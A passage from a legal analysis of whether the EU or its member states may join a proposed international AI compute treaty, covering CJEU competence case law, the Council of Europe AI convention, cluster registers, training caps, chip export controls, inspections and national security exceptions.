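Two more rulings followed within three months. Opinion 1/13 concerned the 1980 Hague Convention on child abduction, under which existing parties decide whether to accept a newcomer as a treaty partner. The Commission wanted the Union to decide this for eight countries, including Morocco and Singapore. The Court agreed that the Union had exclusive competence to do so. A Union regulation already required national authorities to cooperate in abduction cases, and this cooperation could suffer if a case involved two member states and only one had accepted the newcomer. If the Union had a law on compute clusters, an AI treaty that only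 23 of the 27 member states joined could disrupt that law in much the same way.

Italy made electricity importers buy green certificates, and exempted renewable power from outside the Union only if the exporting country had an agreement with Italy on certifying its origin. When the Italian authorities fined Green Network over imports from Switzerland, the company challenged Italy's power to make such an agreement. The Court held in Green Network (C-66/13) that Italy had no such power, because a Union directive had already harmonised how member states certify green electricity. A cloud company fined under a national law that implemented an AI treaty could similarly argue that the state had no power to join the treaty.

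The CJEU's *Opinion Marrakesh Treaty* (3/15, 2017) was a harder case. The Marrakesh Treaty requires its parties to let people make copies of books for blind readers without the copyright holder's consent. The Union's copyright directive allowed but did not oblige member states to create such an exception. According to the Solicitors Journal, the member states argued that this option left the competence shared. The Court disagreed because the states could choose whether to have an exception but could not set its limits themselves. Any exception had to meet the directive's conditions, for instance that the copying was non-commercial and directly related to the disability.

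### What the test requires

Under these rulings, the Union has exclusive competence over an agreement if its obligations fall within the scope of Union rules or within an area those rules already cover "to a large extent". Even an agreement that does not contradict Union law falls under exclusive competence if it could undermine the uniform and consistent application of the Union rules or the proper functioning of the system they set up.

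Foreseeable future rules count in deciding whether the Union alone may join a treaty, but it is unclear how much. In each of the six cases, the Union already had a law on the subject, so none was decided on the basis of a proposed law alone.

Minimum standards are an exception. If a Union law sets only minimum standards and lets member states go further, a treaty that also sets only minimum standards need not affect it. The Court explained this in 1993 in Opinion 2/91, on an international labour convention about chemicals at work. Verellen (2017), in *Opinion 3/15 on the Marrakesh Treaty*, reads the Marrakesh ruling as reaffirming it.

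A party that claims the Union has exclusive competence must prove it. The Commission failed to do so in 2018 in a dispute over proposed marine reserves around Antarctica (C-626/15 and C-659/16). The Union had rules on fishing there, but the Commission had not shown that those rules covered enough of the field.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The closest precedent for an AI treaty is the framework convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 member states, separate from the EU. The convention sets general principles on AI, human rights and democracy. It excludes national security, defence and most research on systems not yet available for use.

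The Commission negotiated the convention for all 27 EU members. According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until the member states gave them a mandate in November 2022, and serious negotiation began only the following spring. The delay also gave the AI Act time to advance. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) explains that the Commission negotiated under the part of Article 216(1) on agreements likely to affect common rules. The AI Act was still a bill when the Commission got its mandate, so that argument must have depended partly on future rules. The Act was in force by the time the Union signed the convention in September 2024.

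*Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080*, adopted on 21 April 2026, approved the convention for the Union. According to the decision, the people and activities the convention covers, and its main provisions, "coincide to a large extent" with the AI Act, which is complemented by other Union laws, including those on discrimination, data protection and product safety. Concluding the convention may therefore affect common rules, so the Union has exclusive competence and only the Union should become a party.

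In 2024, the European Commission argued that the two texts had the same scope. Its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) was more cautious and used the wording that the Council later adopted. The legal result was the same, because Article 3(2) does not require their scope to match exactly.

Under Article 3 of the decision, the Union must implement the convention exclusively through the AI Act and other relevant Union law. The decision thus settles both who joins and who legislates. This was easy for the convention because most of the legislation already existed. A decision on a compute treaty could not copy the clause, because no Union law yet requires anyone to report a compute cluster.

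The European Parliament consented to the Council of Europe's AI convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In June, the Dutch government's treaty database listed the Union as the only party to have ratified, and listed no EU member state as a signatory (Verdragenbank, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force.

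The Union could lose influence by joining alone. If each party had one vote in the convention's Conference of the Parties, the Union would have one vote, while its member states might have had 27 by joining separately. Recital 6 of the decision therefore commits the Union to seeking 27 votes when the parties negotiate the conference's rules of procedure, which they must adopt by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force. If the Union does not get 27 votes, the Commission should propose authorising the member states to accede alongside it. The Union would still have exclusive competence, and the states would join with its permission.

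The draft compute agreement gives ordinary parties no vote, so 27 European parties would have no more formal power than one. The Executive Council makes the decisions and may invite selected other parties to its debates. Scher and colleagues leave the council's eventual membership to negotiation, so a European government that wanted influence would have to bargain for a seat.

Recital 8 limits the decision's value as a precedent. It states that the division of competence for any future international agreement, "including in the area of AI", must be assessed in light of that agreement's specific features. It also calls it "of the utmost importance" that the Union and its member states can continue to play a "direct and active role". A recital cannot change Article 3(2), and the Court would examine each treaty separately anyway. But the Commission can hardly cite the decision as proof that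 AI treaties in general belong to the Union. The convention mostly repeats in general terms what the AI Act already requires in detail, whereas a compute treaty would add duties that Union law does not contain.

### Cluster registers

Article 3(2) applies only "in so far as" an agreement affects common rules, so the clauses of a compute treaty need separate analysis. The Court analysed a trade agreement with Singapore chapter by chapter in its 2017 opinion (Opinion 2/15). It found that the Union had exclusive competence over most of the agreement, but not over the parts on non-direct investment and on disputes between investors and states (Segura Serrano 2017). The Court also held that an article of the founding treaties is not itself a common rule. The Union's power to legislate on clusters under Article 114 therefore has no effect under the AETR rule until the Union uses it.

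The best argument that only the Union may agree to the register in Article V of the draft depends on how broadly the Court defines the area of law involved. If the area is general-purpose AI and the computing power behind it, Union law already covers much of it, including through the AI Act's duties to report training compute. The Court took a similarly broad view of broadcasters' rights, and it could treat the monitoring of computing capacity in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act as a foreseeable development of Union law.

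The opposing argument is that the AI Act and the register impose different duties on different people. If Finland reported every cluster on its territory to a treaty body, providers would still have the same obligations under the AI Act, and the Commission could enforce them as uniformly as before. The cybersecurity directive that requires data-centre companies to register is closer to the subject, but it sets minimum standards that member states may exceed. The cloud bill, as proposed, creates no reporting duty for individual operators.

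The case against exclusive Union competence is stronger here. In the broadcasting case, Union law already protected the same broadcasters against much of the same conduct, but the AI Act has no comparable rules for the owners of chips. Competence over the register is therefore probably shared for now.

### Training limits

Article IV of the draft caps new training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of models that existed before the agreement at 10²³ FLOP. Monitored runs below these limits may start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site have approved them in writing, and either country can refuse.

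These limits would affect the AI Act directly, because it fully harmonises national rules and sets no maximum size for a model. If only some member states joined the agreement, they would have to ban the development of models that the Act allows companies to sell, and the single market would have two incompatible sets of rules for the same product.

Governments that wanted to keep their competence would point to the AI Act's exemption for research and development before a model's release. Training happens at that stage, so they could argue that the treaty regulates something the Union has chosen not to regulate. The Commission treated matching exemptions for research and security as evidence that the AI convention and the AI Act had the same scope, but the draft agreement has no such exemptions.

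This objection has some force for a model that a university trains purely for science. It is weak for commercial models, because a ban on training a model also keeps it off the market. The Union would probably have exclusive competence over a cap on commercial training, though not over military training runs.

### Chip exports

Article 3(1) gives the Union exclusive competence over the common commercial policy, its trade policy towards the rest of the world, so it does not need the AETR rule for exports.

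Article VI of the draft would greatly affect European trade. It creates a presumption against any sale of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. Chip sales between parties would normally get approval, but equipment sales would need a consensus of the Executive Council. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Under the consensus rule, the United States or China could block the sale of an ASML machine to a factory in Japan, even if Japan had joined.

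These rules would still be part of trade policy despite their security purpose. In two German cases in 1995 (C-70/94 and C-83/94), the Court held that export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses belong to trade policy even if a state adopts them for security reasons.

The member states' best answer is that they already make many of the decisions. National authorities issue the export licences, and governments may restrict additional goods on public-security grounds, as the Netherlands has done since 2023 for some chipmaking machines. But the states exercise these powers under a Union regulation, which suggests that the Union holds the competence and has let them use part of it.

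Member states have a better case on clauses that concern trade only loosely. In the Marrakesh opinion, the Court refused to treat the non-commercial exchange of copies for blind readers as trade. EU Law Analysis (2017) quotes the Court's warning against "an excessive extension of the field covered by the common commercial policy". A French company that moves its own servers from Lyon to Milan is not trading with the rest of the world, and neither is a chip factory that obeys an annual production limit, which Article VI would let the Executive Council impose. The Union's exclusive competence over trade would cover sales across its external border, but probably not rules on such moves or production limits.

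### Inspections

Under Article VII, parties would accept continuous checks at their declared clusters. The methods could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and a way to disable chips remotely. Article X would also allow challenge inspections at suspected sites, up to 20 a year in each party's territory. Before the inspectors arrive, officials from another party could search people and vehicles leaving the site.

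The best argument for exclusive Union competence is that inspections only serve the treaty's main obligations, so whoever is competent for those obligations should also be competent for inspections. The Court accepted a similar argument in a case about a convention on pirate decoders for pay television (C-137/12). According to EU Law Radar's summary of a government ministry's letter, the ministry argued that the member states remained competent for the convention's article on seizing and confiscating equipment because the Union had not legislated on the matter. In 2013 the Court held that the convention's main purpose was connected with trade and that only the Union could sign it.

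Confiscating illegal decoders, however, is a routine way to enforce a ban on selling them, whereas admitting Chinese officials to a German data centre at 24 hours' notice is a substantial obligation in itself. It would need police powers that belong to the member states, and some of the sites would be military. No Union law deals with foreign inspectors at data centres, and the Commission's power to evaluate models under the AI Act is quite different.

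Article X also requires protection for whistleblowers, including asylum. Scher and colleagues cite the AI Act as a precedent because its preamble refers to the Union's general whistleblower rules. But the directive that sets those rules lets member states give more protection, so it falls under the exception for minimum standards. The Union's asylum law is detailed, which would give it a stronger claim to exclusive competence over the promise to take in foreign informants. For inspections, the argument against exclusive competence is clearly better.

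### Legislating first

A new Union law could give the Union exclusive power over treaty duties to register clusters. If Parliament and the Council adopted a regulation requiring owners across the Union to declare their clusters, with one threshold, one format and no national variations, any part of a treaty covering the same declarations would fall within the scope of common rules. A member state could then no longer join that part without the Union's authorisation. The law could also expressly provide for the Union to conclude such a treaty, which would satisfy Article 3(2) on a separate ground.

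The wording of an EU reporting law would determine how much treaty-making power passed to the Union. If the law set a minimum and let member states demand more detailed declarations, that power might remain shared. If it covered only commercial clusters, the Union would have a weaker claim to exclusive power over a treaty that also covered university clusters. A clause stating that member states kept their power to make treaties would probably not preserve it, because legislation cannot override Article 3(2) TFEU.

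Governments might resist such a law even if they had no objection to a European register. The Council would normally adopt the law by qualified majority, which requires 55% of the member states with 65% of the Union's population. It could usually approve the treaty by the same majority, and a treaty that the Union concludes binds all its members. A government could therefore vote against both the law and the treaty and still have to carry out the treaty, whereas it could refuse if the member states had to ratify the treaty themselves.

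Member states would lose their seat at one negotiation and also the power to make some agreements of their own. After a full cluster law, for example, France could not agree with Japan to exchange registers, even if it thought the Union's negotiations were going too slowly. And because the protocol on shared competence does not limit Article 3(2), a government might lose treaty-making power over more than the points the law regulated.

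Finally, a compute treaty might be settled before the Union has passed a cluster law. The Commission was able to slow the talks on the AI convention partly because EU members make up more than half of the Council of Europe. It would have far less influence over a compute treaty led by the United States and China. If those two countries settled a text first, the Commission would have to base its claim to exclusive competence over the register on a bill.

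## Mixed agreements and treaties open only to states

When a treaty goes beyond the Union's exclusive competence, the Union and its member states usually join it together, as they did with the Minamata Convention on mercury. A compute treaty that covered chip exports, cluster registers and inspections would probably become a mixed agreement of this kind. EU law would often allow the Council to let the Union join alone, but the Council decides against it for political reasons.

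### When the member states have to join

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court in the 2017 rail case (C-600/14) on when the member states must be parties to a treaty alongside the Union. According to the summary of his test in Niedźwiedź's *Case C-600/14 Germany v Council (OTIF)* (2019), such a mixed agreement is legally necessary only if one part of the treaty falls within the Union's competence, another falls within the member states' exclusive competence, and neither part is ancillary to the other. If the Union and the member states share competence over the whole treaty, the Union may conclude it alone.

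The Court's opinion on the Singapore trade agreement (2/15), issued earlier that year, had seemed stricter. The Court held that the Union could not approve the agreement alone because it shared competence over investor disputes and non-direct investment, such as buying shares without gaining control of a company. The Union also shared competence over general chapters, such as the one on transparency, as far as they served those two subjects, according to the conclusion reproduced in IPPT's *Free Trade Agreement between the EU and Singapore does not completely fall*. IISD's *ECJ rules that European Union–Singapore FTA requires ratification by EU member states* (2017) reported that national and regional parliaments would also have to ratify the agreement.

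In the rail case, the Court explained that on non-direct investment it had only noted that there was no majority in the Council for the Union to act alone. It had treated investor disputes differently, because the agreement would have taken cases away from national courts, which the Court had said required the member states' consent.

By this reasoning, the Union could join a treaty without its member states if the treaty contained only a cluster register, even if competence over the register is shared. Inspections look more like the investor disputes, since foreign officials would do work that otherwise belongs to national police and regulators. If inspectors could also enter military sites, the member states would almost certainly have to be parties.

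Governments have a reason to insist on joining a treaty alongside the Union even where the law does not require it. Szpunar pointed out that once the Council had used the Union's shared competence in the rail organisation, Germany could no longer use its own. A government that let the Union join a compute treaty alone would similarly give up part of its freedom to act on clusters.

### Waiting for the last government

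The Council usually waits until every member state is ready to be bound before letting the Union conclude a mixed agreement, a practice lawyers call "common accord". The European Parliament asked the Court about this practice because it was holding up the Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women. The Union had signed the convention in June 2017, but more than four years later the Council had still not adopted a decision to conclude it. Six member states had not ratified by November 2020, according to Agence Europe's *EU can conclude Istanbul Convention without common agreement of all Member States*.

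Under the Court of Justice's *Opinion 1/19* (2021), which concerned the Istanbul Convention, the Council may extend its discussions in the hope of common accord among the member states, but it may not make common accord a condition. The founding treaties provide for a decision by qualified majority, and such a majority can close the debate at any time, so no individual government has a veto. The Union joined the convention in June 2023, when six member states were still outside it.

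A compute treaty could end up with the same gaps. If Austria did not join, for example, it would still be bound by the Union's commitments but not by those that only a state could give, such as access to Austrian military sites.

The opinion also dealt with Ireland and Denmark, which have special arrangements for EU law on justice and home affairs. The Istanbul Convention has only three articles on asylum, but they form a separate chapter, so the Court held that they needed their own legal basis. It allowed the Council to adopt separate decisions for matters covered by these arrangements and for the rest. The draft agreement's promise of asylum for whistleblowers is a single commitment in a much longer text, so it would probably count as incidental. If negotiators expanded it into a chapter, Ireland could stay out of the Union's decision on that part.

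### Letting the Union in

The Union can join only if the treaty allows it. The Convention on Nuclear Safety has a typical clause allowing this, which the Court of Justice's *Commission v Council* (2002) quotes in full. It lets regional organisations of sovereign states join if they have competence to negotiate, conclude and apply agreements on the subject. Within that competence, they have the rights and responsibilities of states. They must declare who their members are, which articles apply to them and how far their competence extends, and they get no vote in addition to those of their members.

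Such a clause would remove most of the wording problems in the draft agreement. In the nuclear case, the Council argued that a provision on "national" safety requirements could concern only states. The Court disagreed, because regional organisations take on the responsibilities of states wherever they have competence. With a similar clause, the draft's references to a party's "country" need not exclude the Union.

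The declaration of competence is supposed to show the other parties whom they are dealing with. In the nuclear case (C-29/99), the Commission and the Council disagreed about how much it should cover. The organisation that joined was Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which is legally separate from the Union but shares its institutions. The Commission wanted the declaration to cover subjects including emergency plans and the siting, design and operation of nuclear plants. The Council cut the list to an article on radiation protection and a paragraph on informing the public and neighbouring countries about emergencies, arguing that only the member states could regulate the opening and operation of nuclear plants.

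The Court held that the declaration had to be complete, in the interest of the other parties, and annulled the Council's version to the extent that it omitted other competences. Euratom could not license nuclear plants, but it could require the member states to run a licensing system that protected health. The Council should have taken into account even Euratom's power to make non-binding recommendations on safety assessments. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 29 April 2004 amending Commission Decision 1999/819/Euratom* (2004) contains the corrected text, which declares shared competence over Articles 7 and 14 to 19. By then Euratom had been a party for four years with a declaration that understated its powers.

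The Court did not require Euratom to declare competence over reporting as such. Parties to the nuclear convention report on how they meet their other obligations, so the reporting duty follows from those obligations. The register in Article V of the draft agreement is a separate obligation with its own content and deadlines, so a declaration for a compute treaty would have to cover it.

Even a complete declaration can be hard for outsiders to use. For the Law of the Sea Convention, the Community claimed exclusive competence over marine-pollution rules only where they affected the Community's common rules, and attached a list of its laws. For the rail convention, the Union made a similar statement and added that its competence was "subject to continuous development". A Chinese official who wanted to know who was responsible for a cluster in Rotterdam would have to work through the case law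 on Article 3(2). Because Europe would have only 36 hours to acknowledge a concern, its declaration would also need to name an office that could reply for both the Union and the state concerned.

### What binds member states inside a mixed agreement

A member state that joins a mixed agreement is a party in its own right, but EU law still limits what it may do under the agreement. Article 4(3) of the TEU requires the Union and its members to help each other carry out their tasks under the founding treaties, a duty known as sincere cooperation. In 2010 Sweden was found to have breached the earlier version of this rule. The Community and all its members belonged to the Stockholm Convention, which restricts persistent toxic chemicals. In July 2005 Sweden proposed on its own that the convention should cover PFOS, a chemical used in stain repellents and firefighting foam. The Community had no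 rules on PFOS at the time, and the Commission did not claim exclusive competence.

The judgment (C-246/07, published on BAILII) shows that little is needed to restrict a government in this position. The Council had made no formal decision about PFOS, but the Court found a common strategy not to propose the substance yet, which it reconstructed from general Council conclusions and the minutes of a working party. Cost was one reason for the strategy, since developing countries might have asked for more financial aid. Sweden's proposal could also have led to an amendment that bound the Union. Because the convention lets either the Union or its members vote, but not both, Sweden could have deprived the Union of its vote by casting its own.

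Delgado Casteleiro and Larik, in *The Duty to Remain Silent*, object that the Court has turned a duty to make best efforts into a strict duty to refrain from acting, mainly for the member states. The United Kingdom made the related argument in the case itself that the Commission's approach would give the Community exclusive competence in all but name. The objection is serious where the Union keeps putting off a decision, but less convincing in the case of Sweden, which acted eight days after the working party postponed the question.

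Under a compute treaty, a member state could break EU law by proposing a lower threshold for reporting clusters while the Council was still working on a common position. It might have to hold back the proposal even if the EU and its member states shared competence over clusters.

EU law also restricts complaints by one member state against another. In 2001 Ireland began arbitration against the United Kingdom under the Law of the Sea Convention to stop the MOX nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield from polluting the Irish Sea. The Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2006) (C-459/03) held that Ireland had no right to bring the case. The Community had joined the convention and already regulated most of the matters in dispute, so the relevant provisions were part of Community law. Only the Court of Justice could settle a dispute about them between two member states.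 Ireland should also have informed and consulted the Community institutions first.

Suppose France suspected an undeclared cluster in Belgium. If a Union law covered cluster declarations, the MOX ruling suggests that France should take any legal dispute with Belgium to the Court of Justice. France would first have to go to the Commission, which has three months to give an opinion. The draft agreement calls for an explanation within five days. The ruling might not prevent France from reporting its suspicion to the treaty's Executive Council, because the Council is a political body and Ireland had taken the MOX dispute to a tribunal.

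Negotiators could reduce the conflict by copying a clause of the Law of the Sea Convention under which the convention's own dispute procedures give way to others that lead to a binding decision. The clause would have to cover only legal disputes and leave inspections unaffected, because the United States and China would hardly agree to leave a suspected cluster alone until the EU's Court of Justice had ruled.

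The Commission can sue a member state for breaking a mixed agreement. In 2002 it won a case against Ireland (C-13/00), which had failed to join the current version of the Berne Convention on copyright by the deadline in the Agreement on the European Economic Area. In 2004 it won a case against France over a hydroelectric plant that was discharging large amounts of fresh water and silt into the Étang de Berre, a saltwater lagoon near Marseille. Two mixed agreements required France to limit such pollution.

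France argued that the Court had no jurisdiction because no directive regulated discharges of this kind, according to Ecolex, an environmental-law database. The Court of Justice rejected the argument in *Commission of the European Communities v French Republic* (C-239/03, 2004) because Community law covered the field "in large measure". France also had a duty to the Community to carry out the agreements, since the Community had assumed responsibility for their performance.

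For a cluster register, the Commission would have to show that Union law covered the field to a similar extent. It would struggle to show this with the AI Act, for the same reasons that competence over the register is probably shared. Once the Union adopted a cluster law, the Commission could sue a government that failed to submit its register, relying on both the law and the treaty.

### Who answers for a missing declaration

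If a company in Dublin hid 500 H100s and the register for Ireland omitted them, the other parties to the treaty would want to know whom they could hold responsible.

If the Union is the only European party to the treaty, it is responsible for the breach, even if Irish officials made the mistake. If only the member states are parties, Ireland is responsible. It cannot excuse itself by blaming a badly drafted EU regulation, because EU members cannot reduce their obligations to outsiders through arrangements among themselves.

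Under a mixed agreement, the EU and its member states may both be responsible for a breach. In a 1994 case about development aid (C-316/91), the Court held that the Community and its member states were jointly liable for every obligation under the Lomé Convention, except where the convention provided otherwise. In 2011 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, published general rules on the responsibility of international organisations. Under these rules, which are not binding, a state and an organisation can also be responsible for the same breach. Special rules override them, so the drafters of a compute treaty could assign responsibility differently.

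The Stockholm Convention lets the Union and its members decide how to divide responsibility for its obligations. In its declaration, the Community accepted responsibility for those "covered by Community law in force". If the Union used this formula for a compute treaty, Ireland would be responsible for the missing chips until the European Parliament and the Council passed a law on clusters, after which the Union would be responsible. The other parties would have to follow European legislation to know when responsibility had passed to the Union.

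The Law of the Sea Convention better protects parties outside an organisation. Any party may ask the organisation or its members which of them is responsible for a particular matter. If they do not reply within a reasonable time, or give contradictory answers, they are jointly and severally liable, so the other party can hold any of them responsible for the whole breach. A compute treaty could use the same rule but set a deadline in hours instead of "a reasonable time".

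Responsibility would have heavier consequences under the draft agreement than under most environmental treaties, because the Executive Council could call for sanctions. If the Union were responsible for the company in Dublin, sanctions could affect chip buyers in all 27 countries. Governments that trusted their own inspectors more than their neighbours' might prefer each state to be responsible for its own register.

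### Treaties open only to states

On a literal reading, the draft agreement would admit only states, so the Union could not join it. The Court dealt with a similar problem in Opinion 2/91, on the chemicals convention of the International Labour Organization (ILO). Only states can belong to the ILO, but the convention covered the classification, packaging and labelling of dangerous substances, on which the Community already had detailed laws. The Court held that the Community could exercise its competence through its member states, acting jointly in the Community's interest. It added that cooperation was all the more necessary because the Community could not conclude the convention itself.

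The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, is a more recent example of a treaty open only to states. Some of its provisions fell under the Union's exclusive competence because they concerned trade policy or the internal market in arms and explosives. The member states therefore needed permission to join, and the Council authorised them in March 2014 to ratify the treaty in the interests of the Union. Each state became a party in its own name, and each submits its own annual report on arms exports and imports.

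The member states could join a compute treaty in the same way. Each would submit its own register, and the Council would authorise them to accept the clauses on chip exports. But an authorisation does not set a common date for ratification. Cyprus, the last EU member to ratify the Arms Trade Treaty, did so in May 2016, more than two years after the Council's decision. The draft agreement limits the supply of chips to non-parties, so a similar delay would disrupt trade inside the single market.

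The Union could also influence what its member states did after joining a treaty. Many EU countries belong to the International Organisation of Vine and Wine, but the Union does not. Under Article 218(9) of the TFEU, the Council sets the Union's position in treaty bodies whose decisions have legal effects. It used this power in 2012 to decide what the member states should say about certain wine standards, and Germany sued (C-399/12). As Peers (2014) explains, Germany argued that the article did not cover positions for the member states and applied only to measures binding under international law. The Court rejected both arguments. The wine organisation's recommendations were not binding in themselves, but they had legal effects because Union law incorporated them.

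If a Union regulation used the treaty body's current threshold to define a covered chip cluster, the Council could probably set a common position on any change to that threshold. This would be of limited use because the draft agreement gives European countries no vote on the threshold.

The Council also depends on the Commission to start the authorisation process. In 2018 the Commission proposed that the Union alone should join the Geneva Act, a treaty that protects the names of regional products and falls within the Union's exclusive competence. The Council added a clause that let any interested member state join as well. It did so because seven member states already belonged to an older version of the agreement, and because the Union would have had no vote by itself. The Geneva Act gives an organisation as many votes as it has members that are parties.

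The Court annulled the Council's clause allowing member states to join in November 2022 (C-24/20). The Council needs a Commission proposal before it can authorise member states under Article 2(1) of the TFEU to act in a field of exclusive competence. The Council can amend a proposal, normally only by unanimity, but it may not distort the proposal's purpose. The Commission had proposed membership for the Union alone, so allowing the states to join went beyond an amendment. The Court kept the authorisation temporarily in force for states that had already used it.

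This ruling probably explains why the Council of the EU, in its decision on the AI convention, left it to the Commission to propose letting member states join. The Commission could block European membership of a compute treaty open only to states, at least for the clauses on chip exports, because the Council could request a proposal but could not write its own. The Commission might demand conditions in return for a proposal, such as a common format for national registers or a right to check them before they went to the technical body.

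### Costs and advantages of joining together

Mixed agreements are slow because a single parliament can hold them up. In October 2016 the Belgian region of Wallonia delayed the signing of the Union's trade agreement with Canada. After the Singapore opinion, the Commission avoided this risk by splitting the Singapore agreement in two. The trade part, which the Union concluded alone, took effect in November 2019. The investment protection part, signed in 2018, still needed national ratifications more than five years later, which is long enough for several generations of AI chips to come onto the market.

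Partial ratification matters more for chips than for some other subjects. Cyprus and Malta were not parties to the rail convention, but neither has a railway. Any country can host a data centre, so a member state outside a compute treaty could become a convenient place to keep undeclared chips. The Union could close part of this gap by requiring declarations in all 27 countries, but it could not force that state to admit the treaty's inspectors.

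The Union and its members can also contradict each other in public. At a meeting of the rail organisation in 2014, Germany voted against the position that the Council had set for the Union. The Commission took Germany to the Court of Justice, which ruled against Germany in *Commission v Germany* (2019) (C-620/16). Under the draft agreement, conflicting data would be a more likely problem than conflicting votes. If the Union and Germany both submitted registers and one was out of date, the technical body might suspect that someone had moved chips without permission.

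The biggest advantage of a mixed agreement is that nobody has to settle first exactly where the Union's powers end. If the Union and all its member states are parties, either the Union or the member states will have the power to carry out each article. If the Union joined alone and the Court of Justice later held that inspections belonged to the member states, the Union would have promised the United States and China inspections it had no power to carry out.

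National ratification also gives a say to the countries that would admit inspectors. A parliament that had voted for inspections would find it harder to object when foreign officials arrived at a data centre and needed help from the local police. This consent matters much less for a register, which mainly requires companies to submit lists of hardware.

Negotiators who wanted Europe to act quickly could put the register of compute clusters in a separate treaty that the Union joins alone, and leave inspections to a mixed agreement. The Union could also sign a single mixed agreement and apply its own part provisionally, as Article 218(5) of the TFEU allows. In either case, the other parties would have to accept that they might receive European registers for several years before they could inspect the listed clusters.

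## National security, defence and foreign policy

Armies and intelligence services also use AI chips, and the register in the draft agreement has no exception for theirs. A government that lets the Union handle commercial clusters might still refuse to let it declare military ones. Article 4(2) of the TEU, Article 346 of the TFEU and Article 2(3) of the AI Act could support that refusal. A government could go further and argue that a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe is foreign policy, a field in which the Union normally decides unanimously and cannot pass laws.

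### Three rules that protect national security

Article 4(2) requires the Union to respect the essential functions of the state and provides that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The EU treaties do not define national security, but in 2020 the Court of Justice described it as the interest in protecting the state's essential functions and the fundamental interests of society, for example against terrorism. An AI system capable of destroying humanity would threaten those interests, so a government could argue that the whole register, including civilian clusters, is a matter of national security.

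Article 346 is narrower. Its first part lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to the essential interests of its security. Its second part lets a state take measures to protect those interests in connection with the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material. The second part would rarely cover AI chips. In a 2012 case about a turntable that the Finnish armed forces wanted for electromagnetic measurements (C-615/10), the Court held that a product with civilian uses falls under this part only if its design makes it specifically military. An H100 is the same product whether an army or a university uses it. The first part suits a register better, because a register consists of information.

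Under Article 2(3), the AI Act does not affect the member states' powers over national security. It also does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of entity uses them. A targeting system that a private contractor runs for an army is therefore outside the Act. The exclusion is narrow, because according to the Act's preamble, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes is still covered, and a military system comes under the Act if the police start using it. The exclusion also covers only AI systems, not the chips that run them, so a law on compute clusters would need its own exclusion.

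### Why claiming security is not enough

Governments have often argued that Article 4(2) exempts anything they do for national security from EU law. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in October 2020 in two rulings on communications data. Privacy International (C-623/17) concerned British rules under which phone and internet companies passed bulk data to the intelligence agencies, and La Quadrature du Net (C-511/18) concerned French rules that made companies store such data. In the French case, the Court held that a national measure's security purpose "cannot render EU law inapplicable". It ruled against general and indiscriminate collection in both cases (*The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation*, 2020), but allowed states facing a serious threat to go further.

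The Court distinguished between what a state does itself and what it makes companies do. If an intelligence service intercepts messages with its own equipment, only national law applies, apart from some EU rules on data protection in law enforcement. If the state orders a phone company to store or hand over data, the company's handling of that data falls under the EU directive on privacy in communications. A duty on cloud companies to declare their chips resembles the second situation.

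Whether a national security exclusion covers private companies depends on how the legislature words it. In 2006, the EU Court of Justice held that airlines' transfers of passenger data fell outside the data protection directive of the time, even though the airlines were private. It later explained in La Quadrature du Net that the directive excluded all processing for public security, whoever carried it out. The AI Act's exclusion is similarly broad. If a law on reporting compute clusters copied it, a company could claim an exemption for chips it used only for an army, but the company would have to declare those chips if the law exempted only the state's own activities.

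The Court also reads Article 346 strictly. In 2018 it ruled against Austria, which had cited security as its reason for awarding passport-printing contracts directly to its former national printing office without inviting other bids (C-187/16). Austria's wish to have one trustworthy printer under official control had not persuaded the Court's Advocate General, according to Sanchez-Graells' *AG Kokott Advocates Restrictive Interpretation of Security-Based Derogations of EU Procurement Law*. A state that relies on such an exception must show that it could not have protected its interests in a less restrictive way (Sanchez-Graells, *Thoughts on the converging exceptions to the EU procurement rules*). A government that wanted to keep a commercial cluster out of a European register would similarly have to explain why a confidential register was not safe enough.

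A pending case at the EU's Court of Justice concerns Elisa Eesti, an Estonian telecoms company that applied in 2022 for permission to use Huawei equipment in its mobile networks. The authorities judged the equipment a risk to national security. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta considered that the Estonian rules fall within the scope of the EU's telecoms code, according to Covington's *CJEU Advocate General Indicates That Communications Network Operators Can Lawfully Be Required* (2026). She would let states exclude risky equipment only if they specifically assess how the company would use it and courts can review whether the decision is proportionate. The Court's summary, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026), adds that a ban of this kind limits the use of property without taking it away, so the company normally gets no compensation. Her opinion does not bind the Court, which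 had not ruled by April, when Just Security published *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court*.

If the Court agrees with Ćapeta, a state that ordered a company to move or switch off its chips for security reasons would probably not have to compensate the company in most cases. But the Estonian rules come under EU law because the telecoms code already regulates networks and their security, and no such code exists for chip clusters. Until the Union adopts one, a company challenging a national security order would have to rely on more general rules, such as the free movement of goods and services.

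EU law can also create procedural rights. In 2013 the Court held in ZZ (C-300/11), a case about an EU citizen whom Britain had refused entry, that a state relying on secret evidence must still tell the person the essence of its reasons. Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, describes a new ruling on Hungary as the latest to reinforce this right. Hungary's immigration authority must follow the security agencies' opinions without being told why they consider someone a threat. A ministry that used a secret assessment to decide which clusters a company had to declare or move could face the same objection if EU law covered the decision.

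Not every national court fully accepts the Court of Justice's approach. After La Quadrature du Net, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, held that French courts must also weigh the EU standards against a national understanding of security, according to *National Security Concerns as an Exception to EU Standards on Data Protection*. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* calls the reach of EU law in this area "unclear and convoluted". That description fits surveillance law, where companies and agencies work closely together. Listing the chips in a building is simpler, but three kinds of site would still cause trouble.

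### The building, the chips or the workload

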